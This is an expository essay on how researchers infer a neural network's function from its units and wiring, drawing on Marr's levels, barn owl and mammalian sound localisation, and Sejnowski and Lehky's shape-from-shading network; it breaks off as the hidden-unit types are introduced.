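# Inferring what a neural network does from its units and wiring

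## Units, wiring and function: what is to be inferred from what

In neuroscience and computing, a network is a set of simple elements, or units, that act on one another through connections. The units are neurons in a brain, artificial neurons in a machine-learning model and transistors in a computer chip. A network's overall function is what the whole network computes or achieves, such as locating a sound or adding two numbers. Researchers want to know this function and how the units produce it, but most of their instruments measure individual units and connections.

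According to an argument that goes back at least to the 1980s, facts about units and wiring are often not enough to work out what the whole network does. An investigator also needs a guiding hypothesis, which is a proposal about the overall function made before anyone knows what the parts contribute. The hypothesis suggests what to look for in the parts, and the findings then support, correct or refute it. Neuroscientists developed the argument for brains. It also applies to mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains an artificial network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, even though researchers there can inspect every connection.

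### What an investigator can measure

The most familiar evidence about a unit is its response to inputs. A unit's receptive field is the pattern of inputs that drives it, and its tuning is the way its activity varies with some property of the input or of behaviour, such as the angle of a line. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of Marr's (1982) book on vision, describes an early success with this kind of evidence. The physiologist Horace Barlow recorded from cells in the frog's retina and found a type that fired most vigorously when a small black disc moved to and fro in its receptive field. Intact frogs that saw such a disc turned towards it, jumped and snapped. The cells looked like "bug detectors", and Barlow later concluded that describing what each nerve cell transmits and how it responds to other cells is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.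 But he had more evidence than his recordings, because he knew that frogs eat flies and had watched the frogs feed.

The same evidence is harder to interpret when the behaviour is less well known. Many neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, questioned the long-held assumption that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. They pointed out that boundaries are rare in images, while most cells in this part of the brain respond best to bars and edges. The cells also respond, less vigorously, to gradual shading. After training an artificial network to recognise curved surfaces, Sejnowski and Lehky proposed that investigators also examine a unit's projective field, the pattern of effects it has on the units it connects to.

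Ablation, which brain researchers call a lesion, means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. It can show that a behaviour depends on the part, at least under the conditions of the test, but working out what the part was doing takes more evidence. *Dynamic systems approaches and levels of analysis in the nervous system* describes circular reasoning about such experiments, in which researchers use assumptions about the system to interpret the effect of deleting a gene, for example, and then cite the result as support for those assumptions.

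Another kind of evidence is the wiring diagram, which lists which units connect to which. A complete one for a nervous system or a region of it is called a connectome. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) assembled a wiring diagram for a tiny roundworm. They mapped both its chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts on the next, and its gap junctions, which couple cells electrically. They also remarked that it remained unclear what insight into function such diagrams could give. Part of the reason is that a list of connections leaves out the parameters that determine how a network runs, such as connection strengths, thresholds and time constants. According to *Mapping mammalian synaptic connectivity*, one could in principle calculate the activity of the full circuit from a map of every connection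 and the dynamics of single units, but computing the output for each input would also require the sign and weight of every connection. Sejnowski and Lehky drew a similar lesson from models of small invertebrate circuits, in which the membrane properties of particular cells proved crucial.

### Two senses of "function"

The word "function" covers both the task that a whole network performs and the contribution that one part makes to that task, which is the part's role. For example, a heart's role in the circulation is to pump blood. Hearts also make sounds, but the sounds are not part of that role.

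*Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975), a paper in the philosophy of science, considers the idea that a part's functions are those of its effects that help the larger system do something. Cummins objected that any effect contributes to some activity of the larger system. Heart activity, for example, keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. He proposed to start instead from a capacity of the whole that needs explaining. One analyses it into simpler capacities of the parts, and a part's function is the capacity that figures in the analysis. The capacity need not be good for the organism. Cummins argued that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, enabling them to fly would still be a function of their wings. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had earlier also tied function to the larger system, but specifically to one of its goal states, according to the Internet Encyclopedia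 of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*.

On either view, to describe a unit's role one must specify which capacity of the whole system is being analysed, even with a complete record of what the unit does.

### A network of five units

A toy network of five units illustrates the difficulty. Its two input units are each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and each connects with strength 1 to both hidden units, A and B, which sit between input and output. A has a threshold of 1, so it fires if at least one input is on. B has a threshold of 2, so it fires only if both are on. The output unit computes A minus B in one version of the network and A plus B in another.

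| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B | Output A − B | Output A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the output is hidden unit A minus hidden unit B, the network computes exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the output is A plus B, the network counts the active inputs. A and B have the same receptive fields and responses in both networks, so recording from them could never show which network they belonged to. When both inputs are on, B cancels A in the exclusive-or network but adds the second 1 to the total in the counter. This difference comes from B's projective field, here the sign of its connection to the output.

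A bare wiring diagram is even less useful. It is identical for the two versions and does not distinguish A from B, since both units receive both inputs and connect to the output. Ablation helps a little. Silencing B changes the output only in the bottom row, from 0 to 1 in one version and from 2 to 1 in the other. Someone who already suspected exclusive-or or counting would see at once what had gone wrong.

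An investigator who knows all the thresholds and signs, and the full table for A minus B, can still describe the function in three ways: the output is 1 when the inputs differ, the output is 1 when an odd number of inputs is on, or the output is the sum of the inputs modulo two (the remainder after division by two). No experiment with the four input combinations can separate these descriptions, because they differ only on inputs that the network cannot receive. If there were three inputs and all were on, an odd number would be on but the inputs would not differ. If an input could take the value 2, then 2 and 0 would differ, but their sum modulo two would be 0.

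As far as behaviour goes, descriptions that agree on every possible input are a single function under three names. The names matter once the network is part of something larger. A hallway lamp with a switch at each end can be wired to light when the switches differ. In a circuit that adds binary numbers, the same operation gives the last digit of the sum, and B, which only cancels A in the lamp, also gives the digit to carry. We can't tell which of these the five units are for by looking only inside them.

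### Fixing, predicting and interpreting behaviour

Disputes over whether wiring explains function often treat three claims as one. The first is that a network's units, wiring, parameters, inputs and starting state determine what it does, which is true of any deterministic network. The second is that an investigator with all of this information can predict the network's behaviour by simulating it. This is true in principle, but fails in practice when parameters are missing or the network is too large to simulate. The third is that the investigator can tell from the same information what the network is for. The case for a guiding hypothesis is an argument against the third claim, and against the second only where parameters are missing.

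In *Computing with Neural Circuits* (1986), Hopfield and Tank used a simulated circuit of seven neurons to distinguish prediction from interpretation. One input axon excites four principal neurons, P0 to P3, and each of these inhibits the other three, in some cases through the remaining neurons. They presented the circuit as a physiologist might encounter it, with the activity of every neuron at several levels of input and a table of all the effective connection strengths. These numbers are enough to simulate the circuit and reproduce its output. They argued that a correct simulation tests the model but does not make the result understandable. The textbook label for such wiring, "lateral inhibition", does not explain the output patterns either.

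They then disclosed the function. The circuit converts a continuous quantity into a four-digit binary number. If X is the level of input and V0 to V3 are the outputs of the principal neurons, each near 0 or 1 once the circuit settles, the neurons' activity moves so as to reduce the quantity

E = ½(X − Σ 2^j V_j)² + Σ 2^(2j−1) V_j(1 − V_j), summed over j = 0 to 3.

The left-hand term is smallest when the binary number the outputs represent is closest to X. The other term is zero when every output is exactly 0 or 1. Multiplying out the square shows that any two principal neurons i and j inhibit each other with strength 2^(i+j), which explains the table's values of 2 between P0 and P1 and 32 between P2 and P3. The input reaches the four neurons with strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 because these are the values of the four binary digits, so someone who knows the task can derive the wiring.

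Inferring function from wiring is harder than the reverse, though Hopfield and Tank did not show it to be impossible. A connection table full of powers of two is a fair clue for anyone thinking of binary numbers. Vlachos, Zaytsev and colleagues (2013), in *Neural system prediction and identification challenge*, tested whether people could do it. They designed small networks of simulated spiking neurons, each to carry out one mathematical, logical or biological function. They gave 20 mathematicians, engineers, physicists and biologists with experience of neuroscience the full connectivity, all the neuron parameters and the means to stimulate and record from any cell. Only one participant came close to identifying a function, for one network of seven neurons, by studying the table of connections before looking at any activity. The same approach failed on the other networks.

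This was a small trial run, judged by hand, and brains are not known to compute the functions it used. Its more lasting result may be the list of things that Vlachos and colleagues found an investigator has to specify before inferring a function: the input units, the output units, the code in which activity carries information, the time scale and the decoding method. A different choice can lead to a different inferred function. In one case, the limited experiments on a network fitted both the function its designers had intended and one they had never considered. Vlachos and colleagues concluded that it makes more sense to narrow down the set of possible functions than to look for a single one.

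We usually know what task a trained artificial network performs, because somebody chose it, but not how its parts accomplish it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers have every weight and every elementary operation, but still could not explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to these. They suspected that brains, too, might be best understood through their rules of learning and development. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, was more hopeful about describing the trained network itself. She granted that a satisfying description might not exist, but thought it reasonable to expect some account more compressed than a list of all weights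 and activities. They disagree about how much structure there is to find, and only work on actual networks can settle that.

### Marr's three levels

Marr's scheme for separating these questions is the best known. He held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The level of computational theory describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The level of hardware implementation describes how the representation and algorithm are physically realised.

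Marr's example is a cash register. It computes addition because addition meets shoppers' expectations of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition. The register's algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure on quite different hardware. Marr called the levels of task, algorithm and hardware only loosely coupled because each leaves a wide choice at the others, which makes it risky to infer a task from a mechanism.

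He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. Wiring and interactions can explain how cells in the retina come to respond as they do, but explaining why their receptive fields are circular, with an excitatory and an inhibitory region, requires some mathematics of what it takes to extract useful information from an image. In the toy network, the thresholds and connections are hardware and "subtract B from A" is the algorithm. Computational theory addresses whether the result is a comparison or the last digit of a sum.

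The number of levels is not fixed, and Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four, with a separate one for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's three levels*, raised the more serious objection that the word "level" mixes up two kinds of shift in explanation: a change of grain, from fine detail to coarse, and a change of context, from what a thing does by itself to what it does within something larger. The objection matters here because describing a group of units more coarsely does not by itself reveal what the group is for.

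### Working from both ends

Marr's scheme leaves open where an investigator should begin, a question Sejnowski and Lehky took up in a 1987 paper written as a short course for neuroscientists. Bottom-up modelling builds a circuit from detailed data on its neurons. In their view, it is most useful when the circuit's function is already known and knowledge of the circuit is almost complete, down to the biophysics. Neither condition held for most of the vertebrate brain. Top-down modelling starts from an ability, such as depth perception, and designs a simplified network that has it. These models are often too general to compare with recordings from real neurons, and at best demonstrate one way of solving the problem. Neither approach was ideal alone, so Sejnowski and Lehky called for models constrained by both the neurons and the task.

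Sejnowski and Lehky used constraints from both perception and neural circuitry to model binocular rivalry. When one eye sees vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones, a person perceives first one image and then the other, each typically for about a second. Perceptual experiments showed, for instance, that raising the contrast in one eye shortens the periods in which the other eye dominates. Reciprocal inhibition, in which two groups of neurons suppress each other, was known to be common throughout the nervous system. Sejnowski and Lehky therefore proposed a left and a right neuron, each inhibiting the other through an intermediary. This circuit alternates only if the inhibition is at first strong enough to switch off the other side and then weakens until the other side can recover. If the inhibition is too weak from the start, both sides stay partly active, much as the two eyes' images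 fuse in normal vision. The same wiring can thus produce rivalry or fusion, depending on the initial strength of the inhibition.

From this they predicted that inhibitory connections act at a stage before the two eyes' signals converge, and that the inhibition weakens as the two images become more alike. They acknowledged that the model contained no mechanism by which the likeness of the images could alter the inhibition, and that the only recordings of neurons switching in step with rivalry were unpublished. They did not think these gaps disqualified the model, because a good model, they wrote, suggests new and promising experiments even if its details turn out to be wrong. That is a generous standard for a guiding hypothesis, and it leaves open how an investigator would discover that the hypothesis itself, and not just a detail, was mistaken.

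## How barn owls locate sounds: moving between function and parts

An investigator who starts from a hypothesis needs a way to find out if it is wrong. The usual procedure is a repeated cycle. The investigator describes a behaviour, proposes the computation behind it, and divides that computation into roles that parts of the network might play. They then predict what the units and wiring should look like if the proposal is right, and check by measuring or intervening. If the predictions fail, they revise either the roles or the proposed function. Researchers who study how animals locate sounds have repeated this cycle several times, with a hypothesis that fitted the barn owl very well but small mammals rather badly.

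### From a behaviour to a computation

A barn owl can locate a sound in the dark using only its ears. The cochlea, the organ of the inner ear that turns vibrations into nerve signals, separates sounds by frequency, whereas the retina receives light from different places on different parts of its surface. The owl's brain therefore has to work out a sound's direction from differences between the two ears. It finds horizontal direction from the interaural time difference, the gap between the sound's arrival at one ear and at the other, and vertical direction from the difference in loudness.

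If a sound travels 6 cm farther to reach the owl's left ear than its right, it reaches the left ear only about 175 microseconds (millionths of a second) later, since sound travels at about 343 metres per second and 0.06/343 is about 0.000175. Animals can detect differences in arrival time that are far shorter than a nerve impulse. According to *A matter of time*, Joris and Yin's 2007 review of research on mammals, people can distinguish differences of 10 to 20 microseconds, about a fiftieth of the length of an impulse.

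In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a network to turn such a gap into a direction. He imagined a row of units, each receiving signals from both ears. A unit fires most when impulses from the two sides arrive together, which makes it a coincidence detector. The axons, the fibres that carry the impulses, differ in length from unit to unit and so act as delay lines. If a sound reaches the left and right ears at times t_L and t_R, and the signals then take times d_L and d_R to reach a particular unit, that unit responds most strongly when

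t_L + d_L = t_R + d_R, or equivalently t_L − t_R = d_R − d_L.

A unit is most active when its internal delay cancels the external one. In the example, the left ear lags by 175 microseconds, so the most active unit is the one whose signals from the right ear take 175 microseconds longer to arrive. If impulses travelled at 5 metres per second, a speed chosen for illustration, the axon from the right would have to be about 0.9 mm longer. Neighbouring units have slightly different delays, so the position of the most active one in the row indicates where the sound came from, an arrangement researchers call a place code.

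### Dividing the computation into roles

In terms of Cummins's functional analysis, Jeffress broke down a capacity of the whole system, turning a time difference into a direction, into simpler ones: preserving the timing of the sound, delaying signals by set amounts and detecting coincidences. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguish decomposition, which divides a capacity into simpler operations, from localisation, which assigns those operations to physical parts. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend Marr's levels to researchers studying artificial networks, and use the same two terms for research on a network's physical components. They add that each level constrains the others, since knowing the hardware rules out some algorithms and knowing the task narrows the search for mechanisms.

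Either step can fail. A decomposition may be logical but correspond to nothing in the network, or the parts may interact so strongly that none of them has a separate job. Another philosopher, Carl Craver, proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism. Intervening on the part should change the overall behaviour, and intervening on the overall behaviour should change what the part does. For the owl, silencing the supposed coincidence detectors should impair its aim, and moving the sound should change which of them are active. Passing this test would show that the cells are involved, but not that they have the role Jeffress gave them.

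His scheme is useful as a guiding hypothesis largely because it makes more specific predictions. Units should respond more to both ears together than to either alone. Each should respond most to a particular gap, and together these gaps should cover the range that the animal's head can produce. The delays should also change steadily along the row.

The scheme also needs a stage that the list above leaves out, one that combines the results from different frequencies. A pure tone repeats, so impulses can coincide when they are a whole cycle out of step. At 5,000 cycles per second, which is within the range owls use for this task, a cycle lasts 200 microseconds. A unit tuned to a right-ear lead of 175 microseconds will therefore respond just as well to a left-ear lead of 25. At 4,000 cycles per second, the false match moves to a left-ear lead of 75, but the true match stays at a right-ear lead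 of 175. Comparing frequencies can therefore separate the two. The University of St Andrews' teaching page *Auditory Localization by ITD Analysis* describes such a stage in the owl, where responses add up across all frequencies only at the correct position.

### What Carr and Konishi found

Jeffress based his mechanism on behaviour and a little physiology, and it was hypothetical when he proposed it. Forty years later, in 1988, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported axonal delay lines in the barn owl's nucleus laminaris, a group of brainstem cells where signals from the two ears first meet. The cells receive excitation through axons whose lengths vary systematically, and the delay between the two ears' signals varies with axon length. Further work by Carr and Konishi indicated that each frequency band has a full set of delay lines. These findings closely matched Jeffress's proposal.

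*Cellular Strategies for Frequency-Dependent Computation of Interaural Time Difference* (Yamada and Kuba, 2022) reviews work on the same nucleus in the chicken, where only the fibres from the opposite side of the head form delay lines. Jeffress had drawn delay lines on both sides, but the computation still works with one set because the condition for the strongest response depends only on the difference d_R − d_L.

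The hypothesis also makes sense of features of single cells that a physiologist who had never thought of coincidence detection could measure but would have no particular reason to connect. In the chicken, the cells receive each ear's signals on a separate set of dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. A modelling study that Yamada and Kuba cite estimated that this separation is crucial in preventing signals from only one ear from triggering the cell. Cells that handle higher frequencies have shorter, thicker dendrites and more of a potassium channel that cuts short their response to each input. At high frequencies the impulses come closer together, so a slow cell would respond to impulses that nearly coincide as if they coincided.

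### The same hypothesis in small mammals

Jeffress had human hearing in mind. The findings in the owl encouraged researchers to apply his scheme to mammals generally, which have a corresponding group of cells called the medial superior olive. But in a place code, the time gaps that units prefer have to suit the size of the head. The largest gap between a sound's arrival at the two ears is about 750 microseconds for a human and only about 130 for a gerbil, according to *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons*, a 2024 paper. A gerbil unit that preferred a gap of 300 microseconds would therefore not correspond to any real direction.

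In 2001 David McAlpine and two colleagues published recordings from 520 neurons in the midbrain of guinea pigs, at a stage that receives signals from the medial superior olive. They played noise to both ears and varied the gap between its arrival at each ear. A guinea pig's head produces gaps of up to about 150 microseconds, but most of the neurons responded best to gaps between roughly 150 and 300. Neurons that handled lower frequencies responded best to longer gaps, whereas users of Jeffress's scheme had usually assumed the same range of best gaps at every frequency.

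These results look less odd if the useful part of a neuron's response curve is its slope and not its peak. In mammals the preferred gap averages about one eighth of a cycle, as Encke and Dietz (2022), in *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, note. At 500 cycles per second that is 250 microseconds. Suppose that a neuron's firing, as a fraction of its maximum, follows the simplified curve

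R(t) = ½[1 + cos 2πf(t − D)],

where f is the frequency, t the gap between the ears and D the preferred gap. Let a sound move from straight ahead to a position where t is 10 microseconds. A neuron with D = 250 microseconds goes from 85.4% to 86.4% of its maximum. A neuron with D = 0, which a place code would rely on for sounds straight ahead, drops by only 0.02 percentage points, because its curve is flat at the top. The first neuron's change is more than 40 times as large. The guinea pig neurons did have their steepest slopes near zero. Above about 400 cycles per second their firing changed by 0.1 to 0.2% per microsecond, which is close to the simplified figure.

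McAlpine and his colleagues suggested that mammals judge a sound's direction using two broad channels, one on each side of the brain. The brain would compare how much each side fires, rather than identify which neuron fires most. Most neurons on the left respond most strongly to sounds that reach the right ear first, and most neurons on the right respond most strongly to sounds that reach the left ear first. When a sound moves to the right, activity rises on the left side of the brain and falls on the right. A louder sound raises activity on both sides, so comparing them separates direction from loudness.

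In *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*, Brand, Behrend and colleagues (2002) recorded from the medial superior olive itself, in gerbils, and also found responses inconsistent with a map of directions. The cells receive precisely timed inhibition, which has no role in Jeffress's scheme. When Brand and colleagues blocked this inhibition with the drug strychnine, the neurons' preferred gaps moved to about zero. They concluded that inhibition, not a difference in axon length, shifts the preferred gap away from zero.

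The two studies led many researchers to revise their hypothesis about how the parts perform the function. They still thought that guinea pigs and gerbils locate sounds by time differences, and that the units detect coincidences. But they now thought that a single unit contributes to a total instead of indicating one direction, and they changed their explanation of where its delay comes from. Watching these animals turn towards sounds could not have shown that this revision was necessary, because both codes produce that behaviour.

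### What is still in dispute

The two-channel code has not simply replaced the place code. Joris and Yin argued that much of the evidence against Jeffress came from animals with small heads and from small samples. The gerbil study, for example, recorded preferred gaps for 16 neurons. In cats, natural gaps extend to about 400 microseconds, and neurons that handle frequencies below 1,500 cycles per second have preferred gaps spread throughout that range, as a map would require. Two anatomical studies traced axons into the cat's medial superior olive and found a graded series of lengths on one side. But the estimated delays seemed too short to account for the longest preferred gaps, and evidence for an orderly map was weak.

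Lesion results are also hard to reconcile with a two-channel code. Such a code seems to require a comparison between the two halves of the brain, but cutting the connections between them, at the level of the midbrain or the cortex, has little effect on how well cats or people locate sounds. Damage to one side impairs localisation on the opposite side, whereas one might expect the loss of a channel to disrupt the comparison for sounds from every direction.

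Joris and Yin's most far-reaching objection is that the two-channel hypothesis takes too narrow a view of what the cells are for. Two ears help a listener locate sounds, but they also help the listener pick out a faint sound in a noisy place. When the same noise and a faint tone are played to both ears, people can hear the tone at a level 15 decibels lower if it is inverted in one ear than if it is the same in both. The inverted tone makes the signals at the two ears slightly less alike. Neurons are most sensitive to that change near the peak of their response curve and least sensitive on the slope. A system designed only for locating sounds would put its slopes at the centre, so it would be poor at detecting faint sounds there. But people detect faint sounds best at the centre.

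Encke and Dietz replied with a mathematical version of the two-channel code. They wrote the sounds at the two ears as complex-valued signals l and r, which record both strength and phase (the position within a cycle) at each moment, and defined

γ = ⟨l* r⟩ / √(⟨|l|²⟩⟨|r|²⟩),

where the angle brackets stand for averages and the asterisk for the complex conjugate. The angle of γ is the average phase difference between the ears, which indicates direction. Its length, between 0 and 1, measures how steady that difference is. Two unrelated noises have an ordinary correlation of zero, and so do two copies of one noise shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The length of γ distinguishes them: it is 0 for the unrelated noises and 1 for the shifted copies. Two channels that prefer phase differences of plus and minus one eighth of a cycle are a quarter of a cycle apart, and this is enough to supply both the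 angle and the length.

When Encke and Dietz fitted the model's parameters to each experiment, it accounted for 98% of the variation in people's detection thresholds across eight studies. With one set of parameters for all the experiments, it accounted for 93%. Two channels can therefore carry the information that Joris and Yin thought would be lost. This fit is weaker evidence that human brains use the two-channel code, especially since models of Jeffress's type had long predicted many of the same results.

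Undurraga, Luke and colleagues (2024), in *The neural representation of an auditory spatial cue in the primate cortex*, measured the magnetic and electrical signals of people's brains from outside the head. As they increased the time gap between a sound's arrival at each ear, brain activity rose and fell repeatedly, and so did listeners' ratings of the sounds. A simulated population of neurons reproduced this pattern when its preferred gaps lay in a narrow range that depended on frequency, as in other mammals. This counts against the wide, uniform range of the classic scheme, although the measurements pool the activity of many neurons.

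The source of the internal delay is no clearer. Joris and Yin objected that in the one neuron Brand and colleagues showed in detail, blocking inhibition moved the main peak of the response curve but left the side peaks in place. A change in the delay should have moved the whole curve, so they suspected that inhibition affects only the response to a sound's onset. They leaned toward a third source, the cochlea. Vibrations take time to travel along it and reach the low-frequency end last. If a cell's inputs from the two ears come from slightly different points along the two cochleas, one will arrive later, and the same small mismatch produces a longer delay at low frequencies. This would explain why preferred gaps depend on frequency and why they are similar in animals with different heads. But the mismatch would have to be consistently in one direction, and nobody had shown that it is.

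Later recordings inside gerbil neurons did not settle the matter. *In vivo coincidence detection in mammalian sound localization generates phase delays* (2015) reported results that no existing model could explain, and its title attributes part of the delay to coincidence detection itself. Coincidence detection is still the best-supported role for these neurons. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, describes cells in the medial superior olive that fire only when several excitatory inputs arrive almost simultaneously.

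### Whether to begin with the brain or with behaviour

Work on the owl began with a behaviour, which the neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks is generally the wrong place to start. He set out an "inside-out" approach in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019) and in an essay written earlier but published in 2020. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020) quotes both at length and disagrees with them.

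Buzsáki's best argument is about vocabulary. Neuroscientists took terms such as "imagination" and "volition" from philosophy and psychology, where people coined them long before anyone could record from a neuron. He sees "little guarantee that these terms correspond to circumscribed brain mechanisms." If a term doesn't correspond to one thing in the brain, researchers looking for its mechanism may still find correlations but learn nothing from them. He would start with a well-defined physiological pattern, work out how it arises, and then ask what behaviour it supports. Researchers would then base functional terms on what they found. He points to biology, where understanding DNA made it unnecessary to invoke a "vital force" to explain how a seed becomes a tree.

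Poeppel and Adolfi recast the disagreement as a choice between asking "What is a mechanism for X?" and asking "What is Y a mechanism for?" In the owl, the first question is how the bird locates sounds in the dark. The second is what neurons in the nucleus laminaris are for, given that their excitatory inputs arrive through axons of systematically varying length. They doubt that anyone would have described the neurons that way without a behaviour in mind. There are countless things to measure in a brainstem, and someone who wasn't thinking about the two ears would be unlikely to choose the difference in delay between two sets of axons. They argue that the second question sounds reasonable only because investigators already have background knowledge with which to answer it.

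They find the same pattern in Buzsáki's own work on sharp wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. They acknowledge that this research was partly inside-out, because he first described the physiology in detail. But his interpretation, that the bursts search stored experience to predict possible outcomes, draws on ideas about behaviour and thought that the timing of the ripples doesn't supply. Their answer on the vital force is that biologists worked out the main principles of genetics from the outside, by studying inheritance, well before they knew the structure of a gene. They also cite an attempt to infer the workings of a computer chip from standard neuroscientific measurements.

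The argument is stronger on interpretation than on discovery. It says that scientists would hardly have looked for delay lines without the owl's behaviour in mind, but that is a claim about scientists, and Poeppel and Adolfi do not deny that a realistic version of the inside-out approach can work. The mammal studies partly support both sides. Buzsáki could fairly say that a function-first hypothesis had led researchers to expect a map, and that it took large numbers of recordings to expose the problem. Yet the long time gaps that guinea pig neurons prefer are puzzling only to someone who knows how wide a guinea pig's head is and supposes that the animal uses the gaps to locate sounds.

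Poeppel and Adolfi describe actual research as abduction, which means generating candidate explanations from observations and background knowledge and then choosing the best. An investigator can start from either the function or the parts. They disagree with Buzsáki mainly over whether evidence from neurons should count for more than evidence from behaviour, and the history of research on the owl and the guinea pig gives no general reason why it should.

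### A recursive version for brains and artificial networks

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the loop for both neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability. It sets out five principles, plus a "principle 0" that applies to all the others. Each describes a gap between a kind of finding and the conclusion researchers are tempted to draw from it. The right-hand column below applies them to hearing.

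| Principle | What an investigator should ask | In research on locating sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How far does the result depend on the method? | Recording from the medial superior olive is difficult, so most data come from the midbrain |
| 1. Object of study | Is this the right thing to explain the behaviour with? | Single neurons or the total activity of each side |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information or merely contain it? | Two channels can carry enough information to detect a faint tone; people may not use it that way |
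| 3. Role | What does the part do, beyond making a difference? | Blocking inhibition changes responses, but its role is in dispute |
| 4. Organisation | How do the roles depend on one another? | Whether the two sides of the brain have to be compared |
| 5. Invariants | What stays the same elsewhere, and does the answer to principle 1 still hold? | Coincidence detection occurs in birds and mammals; evidence for a map is much weaker in mammals |

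Hu and colleagues take their own examples from other research. For principle 2, they cite studies of human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they do not need for their task.

The example for principle 3 shows that ablation can mislead researchers about what a part does. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, so its effect overstates what the region does. In language models, ablation can instead understate what a component does. When researchers ablate attention heads, which move information between positions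 in a text, later components partly compensate for the loss.

Principle 4 is to combine interventions. Mice that are waiting to make a movement show preparatory activity on both sides of the frontal cortex. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Only together do the two experiments show that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

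In the fifth principle, the investigator returns to the start. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in some language-model circuits stay much the same across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. In such cases, it is more useful to explain the algorithm than any particular component. They stress that the principles need not be followed in order and that a single study may address only some of them.

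The support for this proposal comes from examples of past errors, not from a test of whether researchers who follow it make fewer errors. The proposal also starts from a "behavior of interest" that someone has already chosen, so it is more useful for revising the roles of parts than for revising the overall function. For example, the five principles would not have prompted a researcher studying how guinea pigs locate sounds to ask whether the same cells also help the animals hear a faint sound in noise.

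## A network trained to see curved surfaces: what unit responses leave out

Thanks to Jeffress, researchers knew what to look for in the owl's brainstem before they recorded from it. In the cat's visual cortex, physiologists first recorded the responses to bars and edges, then decided that the cells were boundary detectors. The network that Sejnowski and Lehky trained on curved surfaces was a good test of that kind of inference, because they had chosen the network's overall function and could check how much of it an investigator would have guessed from the units.

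### Recovering curvature from shading

The network's task was to infer a surface's curvature from the shading in its image. At any point on a smooth surface, the curvature depends on the direction of measurement. The largest and smallest values are the principal curvatures, and their directions are always at right angles to each other. On a cylinder, for example, curvature is greatest around the circumference and zero along the length. For a small patch of surface, the network had to give both principal curvatures and their orientation, whatever the direction of the light.

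This is difficult because brightness depends on the light as well as the shape. Take a cross-section through a matte surface, and let s be its slope at some point and θ the angle between the light and the line of sight. The brightness there is proportional to

(cos θ − s sin θ) / √(1 + s²).

Reversing the signs of both s and θ leaves the result unchanged, so a bump lit from one side looks exactly like a hollow lit from the other. Sejnowski and Lehky resolved this ambiguity by assuming that the light always came from above, as people seem to do, and that the two principal curvatures had the same sign. Their network received input from only a small patch of the surface, which they compared to viewing the world through a long narrow tube. They thought a network with input from more of the surface might not need the second assumption.

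They generated 2,000 images of parabolic surfaces, varying the direction of the light, the size and orientation of the curvatures and the position of the surface's centre. The network's 122 input units formed two overlapping arrays of 61, with receptive fields like those of cells in the retina. Half responded to a bright centre with a dark surround, and half to the opposite. Units of this kind do not respond to uniform illumination, so they partly compensate for changes in the light. The input units connected to 27 hidden units, which connected to 24 output units.

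The output units formed four rows of six. Within a row, each unit preferred a different orientation. Two rows represented the larger principal curvature and two the smaller, with one row of each pair for convex surfaces and the other for concave ones. A single output unit's response was ambiguous, because many combinations of curvature and orientation would produce it. The joint activity of several units specified the curvature and orientation. Colour vision similarly depends on the relative activity of three types of receptor in the eye, because no single type can identify a colour.

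Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network by back-propagation, which compares the network's output with the correct one and slightly adjusts every connection to reduce the error. The connections began with small random strengths. After about 40,000 presentations, or 20 per image, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also did well on new images. It represented orientation better than curvature because the output units' preferred curvatures were too far apart for their responses to overlap. More output units would have helped, but would have taken too much computing time.

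### Three types of hidden unit

Most of the hidden units had developed receptive fields with excitatory and inhibitory regions oriented at a particular angle. These resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which physiologists usually describe as bar or edge detectors. But the training images contained no edges, because Sejnowski and Lehky had left out sharp boundaries so that shading would be the only cue. In their *Nature* paper *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) remarked that nobody had previously associated such receptive fields with shading.

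The hidden units' roles became apparent only from their projective fields, in this case their connections to the output units. There were three types.

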